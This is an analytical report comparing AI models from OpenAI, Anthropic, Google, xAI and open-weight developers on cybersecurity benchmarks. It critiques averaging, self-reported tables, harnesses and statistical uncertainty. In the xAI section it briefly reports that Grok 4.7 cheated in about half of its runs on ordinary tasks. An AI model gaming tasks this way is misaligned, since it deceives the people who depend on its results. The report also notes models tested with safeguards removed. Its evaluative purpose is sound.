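Many leaderboards combine several benchmarks into one number. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on the attack tasks and 88.4% on a set of defensive investigations. An average of about 44% would greatly overstate the model's usefulness to a penetration tester and greatly understate its usefulness to an analyst investigating incidents.

An average also gives the most influence to the benchmark with the widest spread of scores, whether or not that benchmark matters to the buyer. If model A scores 97% at explaining advisories and 20% at writing exploits, and model B scores 95% and 40%, B's average is nine points higher. A team that only needs advisories explained would get the wrong recommendation, because A scores higher on that task.

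Even a single benchmark score can average over categories in which models rank differently. Opus 5.5 leads CWE-bench overall but comes first outright in only three of its ten classes of weakness. Astra also leads in three, including cryptography, and Gemini 4 Argon leads in two.

Some indexes use weights with a clear meaning. Kim and colleagues valued each bug at the maximum that Microsoft's reward programme offers for its type, from $500 for a simple crash to $8,000 for a flaw that gives a local user higher privileges. DeepSeek's 19 bugs are worth $68,000 and Grok's 25 are worth $57,500, so DeepSeek ranks higher by value but lower by number. A hospital that can't tolerate any interruption may want to give a simple crash much more than a sixteenth of the weight of a privilege flaw. It can apply its own weights if it has the counts for each type of bug.

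## What the published comparisons show about each developer

Most security benchmarks cover one kind of work, and each tests its own set of models. A buyer comparing developers has to combine several benchmarks or find one that covers more kinds of work. The broadest so far is Sec-ACE, which Cisco's Foundation AI group released on 2 December 2026.

### Sec-ACE

Yang and Karbasi (2026), in *Sec-ACE*, describe 1,294 tasks in four families and a public leaderboard of 28 models. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, gives the leader in each family:

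| Family | Size | What decides success | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | 850 tasks | The exact flag | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Live exploitation | 229 tasks | The flag or a completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Defensive investigation | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | An answer key | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repair | 178 tasks | A model judge | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

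The puzzles come from competitions held between 2023 and 2026. In the exploitation tasks, the agent attacks a running system. These tasks reproduce 97 real vulnerabilities, including the Apache Struts flaw that led to the 2017 Equifax data breach. In the investigations, the agent reads records from Windows networks to work out what an intruder did. The repair tasks come from published advisories, and about 40 of them concern software for building AI systems.

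Within each family, every model runs in the same simple harness, so the scores compare models rather than developers' tools. The results date from 10 November, according to 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026).

No model led all four families, and a first place may not mean much if the runner-up is close. The standard error is 1.4 points for the top puzzle score and 3.3 for the top repair score, which belongs to Fable 5.1. In an unpaired comparison, a rival would have to trail Fable 5.1 by about nine points on repair for the gap to be unlikely to arise by chance. The investigation questions are also not fully independent, because each scenario has about nine of them. If answers within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of Opus 5.5's score would rise from 2.3 points to about 3.8.

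Ten of the 28 models have no offensive results, eight because their providers refuse such tasks or don't serve them. The same ten hold seven of the eight best defence scores. If missing offensive results were unrelated to skill at defence, this would happen less than once in 1,000 cases. The likely explanation is that developers put the tightest restrictions on their strongest models.

GPT-6 Cyber ranked first twice, but against only 17 other models, which don't include most of the best defenders. It is a specialist model, and the ranking doesn't show whether a Claude or Gemini model without safeguards would have beaten it. 商傳媒 reports that some models with offensive scores also refused part of the work. Their scores may therefore understate their skill.

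A family average can also hide a weak point. The best models scored only 64.3% on questions about hunting for threats in Windows records, well below Opus 5.5's overall 76.6%. The score on that task is more useful than the average to a team that wants help with it.

Price did not reliably predict results on the puzzles. The average cost per puzzle ranged from 6 cents for GPT-6 Luna to $3.84 for the most expensive model, yet Luna solved 63.4% of the puzzles, more than any of the three most expensive models. At those prices, running all 850 puzzles would cost about $51 with Luna and $3,264 with the most expensive model.

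The test results call for some caution because the puzzles come from past competitions, so models may remember published solutions, and because the repair scores depend on a model's judgement. Yang and Karbasi also report whether a known exploit still works after each patch and whether the project's hidden tests pass. Those results are also worth checking when comparing models on repair.

### OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra

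Independent tests take time, so a developer's own table is often the only evidence about a new model for weeks. OpenAI published these cybersecurity scores when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

| Test | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% | – | – | 70% | – |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 28.4% | 22.0% | – |
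| ExploitBench, newer flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – | – | – |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 55.9% | – | – | 12.5% | – |
| SEC-bench Pro | 85.4% | 79.1% | – | – | – | – |

Of the 20 cells for other developers' models, 15 are empty, including every Gemini cell. The table has no column for Grok. Google's only model in the table is from its cheaper Flash line, because Gemini 4 came out later that month. The empty cells don't indicate low scores. OpenAI explains that it left Fable out of three science tests because the model refused most of the questions, but it gives no reason for the gaps in the cybersecurity rows. One row is an internal OpenAI test, so other developers may have had no score to report.

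According to the footnotes, the ExploitGym scores in the two Fable columns belong to Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also ran Astra without its production safeguards, so someone with an ordinary account would not get the 42.4% or 30.4% scores. Patience (2026) warns in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that the gap between scores with and without safeguards is large and varies by developer.

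It also matters who ran the competitors' tests. A developer can rerun a rival's model under its own conditions or copy the rival's published score, and OpenAI did both. It reran the Claude models on a health benchmark, but for a design benchmark it used scores that reflect changes described in Anthropic's system card. The footnotes don't specify which method OpenAI used for the cybersecurity rows. Opus 5's 70% on ExploitBench is the only figure in those rows without a decimal place, which may mean that OpenAI copied it.

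On ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol and used its own, slightly smaller version of the benchmark. It says removing the limit had little effect because both models are fast. If Anthropic's scores come from the original version with the time limit, the two developers' scores are from different tests. Astra's 12-point lead over Mythos is about five standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance, but a difference in set-up could account for part of it. Sol and Mythos are level at about 30%, so even a small difference in conditions could put either one ahead.

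The largest gap is on SRE-Bench, where agents analyse compiled programs. Opus 5 scored 12.5% and Sol 55.9%, although Opus beat Sol on BB Arena and came close on DeepsecBench. Refusals may have lowered Opus's score. In the UK institute's tests, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. OpenAI gives no refusal count for Opus, so the 12.5% is weak evidence about Opus's ability.

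OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which favours models with more published runs. Suppose a model is equally capable at five settings, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Reporting the best of the five would add about 1.7 points to its score on average, while a competing model with a single copied score would gain nothing.

Published scores for the same model can differ by more than the gap between competitors. OpenAI lists 79.1% for Sol on SEC-bench Pro, but Build Fast with AI's *Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber vs GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cites a September leaderboard score of 71.2%. If Google had used the lower score in its own comparison, it could have claimed that a model scoring 75% beat Sol.

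Secondhand summaries add further errors. Patience lists DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, among the tests that Fable 5.1 leads, but OpenAI's table has Astra at 74.1% and Fable 5.1 at 67.4%. Important figures from such summaries are worth checking against the original table.

### Google's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

Google's main claim for its specialist security model is a score of 86.2% on CyberGym. SiliconANGLE reports 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison. Build Fast with AI also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, at 85.6%. Google's model leads it by nine tasks out of 1,507, or about half a standard error, so the result doesn't show that Google's model is better than OpenAI's.

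Google DeepMind (2026) disclosed more about the method in July, when it released the previous version, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. It used the scores that competitors had reported for their own models. CodeMender, Google's security agent, called the Google model up to five times to produce one final report. A buyer might reasonably use a cheap model this way, but the score then measures the whole system rather than the model alone.

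Five calls can make a big difference on CyberGym, because an agent can see whether an input crashed the program and keep the one that worked. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber scored 77.5%. If that figure came from five calls, and each call had the same independent chance *p* of success on every task, then

$$1 - (1-p)^5 = 0.775, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.26$$

Calls are not independent in practice, because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks each time, so the true single-call rate was probably well above 26%. The score still can't be compared directly with one from a model that made a single call. Google presents the newer 86.2% as a single-attempt score, but if Google used the same CodeMender set-up, one attempt could again include five calls.

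The other published results are harder to check:

- Google's Chrome security team found 2.6 times as many correct patches with Flash Cyber as with the best of several much larger commercial models. The comparison was internal, and a ratio gives no idea of the sample size, since 13 patches against 5 and 260 against 100 both come to 2.6.
- Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, measured recall 7.5 to 9.7 points higher than that of other leading models, at less than half the cost. It used its own private penetration-testing benchmark.
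- On CWE-bench, which the company Collinear runs, Flash Cyber solved 47.2% of tasks and an unnamed "leading frontier model" solved 47.8%. A buyer can't use this comparison without knowing which model it was.

Google released Flash Cyber on 2 September, and OpenAI released Astra the next day. The companies published scores for the two models on different benchmarks, with none in common. Build Fast with AI rates Flash Cyber 9.5 out of 10 as a defensive model and Astra 9.7 as a "maximum-capability" one, but those ratings can't come from a direct comparison of the published scores.

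xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 includes a result that favours a competitor. On secure code review, GPT-5.5 scored 64.1% and Grok 58.7%. A developer has little reason to exaggerate a loss, which makes the direction of this result more believable than most self-reported wins. Both models now have successors.

### CWE-bench: current models from all four developers

By November, an outside test had current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in one table. This was CWE-bench, the find-and-repair test, in which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave every model high reasoning effort and an hour per attempt:

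| Model | Harness | One attempt | Best of four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | OpenCode | 54.7% | 71.2% | $2.97 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 45.3% | 64.0% | $0.96 |

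With one attempt, Claude, Gemini and GPT score too close together to separate. Grok 4.7 is at least 9.5 points behind them, which is more than two standard errors. But those three models ran in their developers' own harnesses, while Grok ran in OpenCode, a general-purpose one, so the harness may explain part of the gap. In CyberBench, where every model used the same harness, Grok 4.7 was about eight points behind the best models from OpenAI and Google.

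Google's specialist security model scored 47.2% in September, before this version of the benchmark was released. Argon, Google's general model, scored 65.0%, but the tasks may have changed between the two results, so the gap doesn't reliably show that the specialist model is much worse.

The benchmark has 100 public tasks and 150 private ones. Argon scored highest on the public tasks, at 67.8%, but scored 63.2% on the private ones, where Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first at 67.0%. The choice of tasks can therefore decide which developer comes first. With sets of this size, the 4.6-point gap between Argon's scores could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that Argon was trained on the public tasks.

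Meta's Muse Wonder came second overall with 66.1%. A buyer who compared only models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would have missed it.

Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Argon together solved 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, compared with 198 for Opus alone. But the three models had 12 attempts per task between them and Opus had only four, so a fair test would give Opus 12 attempts too. Opus solved 66 tasks on some attempts but not others, which suggests that more attempts would also have raised its total.

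### How far open-weight models trail

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It matched each open model with a closed model that had similar results and counted the months between their releases.

How far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed Claude models depended on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old when GLM-5.2 came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it, on the short tasks, but did worse than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the network attack called The Last Ones.

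AISI is more confident in the short-task result because it has few networks to test on. But only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so the estimate is less certain for the hardest work. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they probably look slightly weaker than they are.

The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the average costs were:

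| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These figures are based on the developers' list prices and exclude tasks that either model sometimes failed, on which a cheaper model might need several attempts.

AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months is how long open models took to match particular closed models, and it may not hold for today's best models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. If the lag held, an open model would have matched those two between August and November. To find out, AISI would have to run newer open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the same tasks.

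### OpenAI

OpenAI has the strongest recent evidence of attack capability. GPT-6 Cyber leads two families of Sec-ACE. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that both Astra models beat the UK institute's hardest simulated network. This evidence is partly independent, but it comes from restricted models or from tests run with safeguards off.

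The evidence on repair is good too. Astra was in the leading group on CWE-bench and had the top scores in cryptography (79.5%) and software supply chains (77.8%). There is less evidence on how well the newest models search a whole repository, because the Cisco localisation benchmark stops at GPT-5.5 and DeepsecBench at GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Sol found the most bugs in the Windows drivers, but that test used compiled code.

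### Anthropic

Claude has the best record on defensive work. Opus 5.5 leads Sec-ACE's investigations and CWE-bench, and Fable 5.1 leads Sec-ACE's repairs. On CWE-bench, Opus 5.5 was strongest in C and C++, where it solved 75.0% of tasks. Each attempt on CWE-bench cost about half as much with Opus 5.5 as with Astra or Argon. These results are from November, and the repair score is for Fable 5.1, not the current Fable 5.2.

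The evidence on attack is older. Mythos Preview far outperformed the public models in the spring exploitation studies. The newest ExploitGym score for a Mythos model comes from OpenAI's table. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026 and found a real jump in exploitation but no clear gain in finding flaws. Later tests have done little to settle the question about finding flaws, because refusals kept Fable 5 out of DeepsecBench and Echo ran Mythos 5.1 only once per project.

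### Google

In recent independent tests of repair, Gemini 4 Argon scored close to the best on both CWE-bench and CyberBench. It also did well on CyberBench's test of whether a model can produce a crashing input, scoring 77.9%. It was the most expensive of the leading models on CyberBench and cost about the same as Astra on CWE-bench.

Evidence about Google's models is much weaker for exploitation and network attacks. The academic exploitation studies used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is at least one generation old, and OpenAI gave no Gemini scores in the cybersecurity rows of its comparison table. The repository-search tests mostly covered older or cheaper Gemini models. Most of the figures supporting Flash Cyber still come from Google or companies connected to it, and only vetted users can try to reproduce them.

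### xAI

Grok has fewer results than the other three, but its results are recent. Its best result was on BB Arena, where Grok 4.6 ranked second by lab. It has done less well on repair.

Grok 4.7 is the newest Grok, but it isn't clearly the best one. It solved three fewer labs than Grok 4.6 at almost twice the cost, and on CyberBench it scored slightly below Grok 4.5 at nearly three times the cost. The differences in score are small enough to be chance, but the higher cost is a reason for buyers to test the older versions first. Gray Swan also found that Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs on ordinary tasks, which is a reason to read the transcripts as well.

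Because the main exploitation studies left Grok out, outsiders have hardly measured its ability to turn a flaw into control of a system.

### Open-weight developers

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the best combination of score and price. It beat Grok 4.7 on CWE-bench at 4 cents per attempt and came within one lab of first place on BB Arena. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads open-weight models on general ability, but it scored 12 points lower than DeepSeek on CWE-bench and solved nine fewer labs on BB Arena. A general ranking is therefore a poor way to choose an open-weight model for security work.

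These scores date from November, but AISI based its estimate of the lag on models from June and earlier. There is still little evidence on how well the newest open models write exploits or take over a network.
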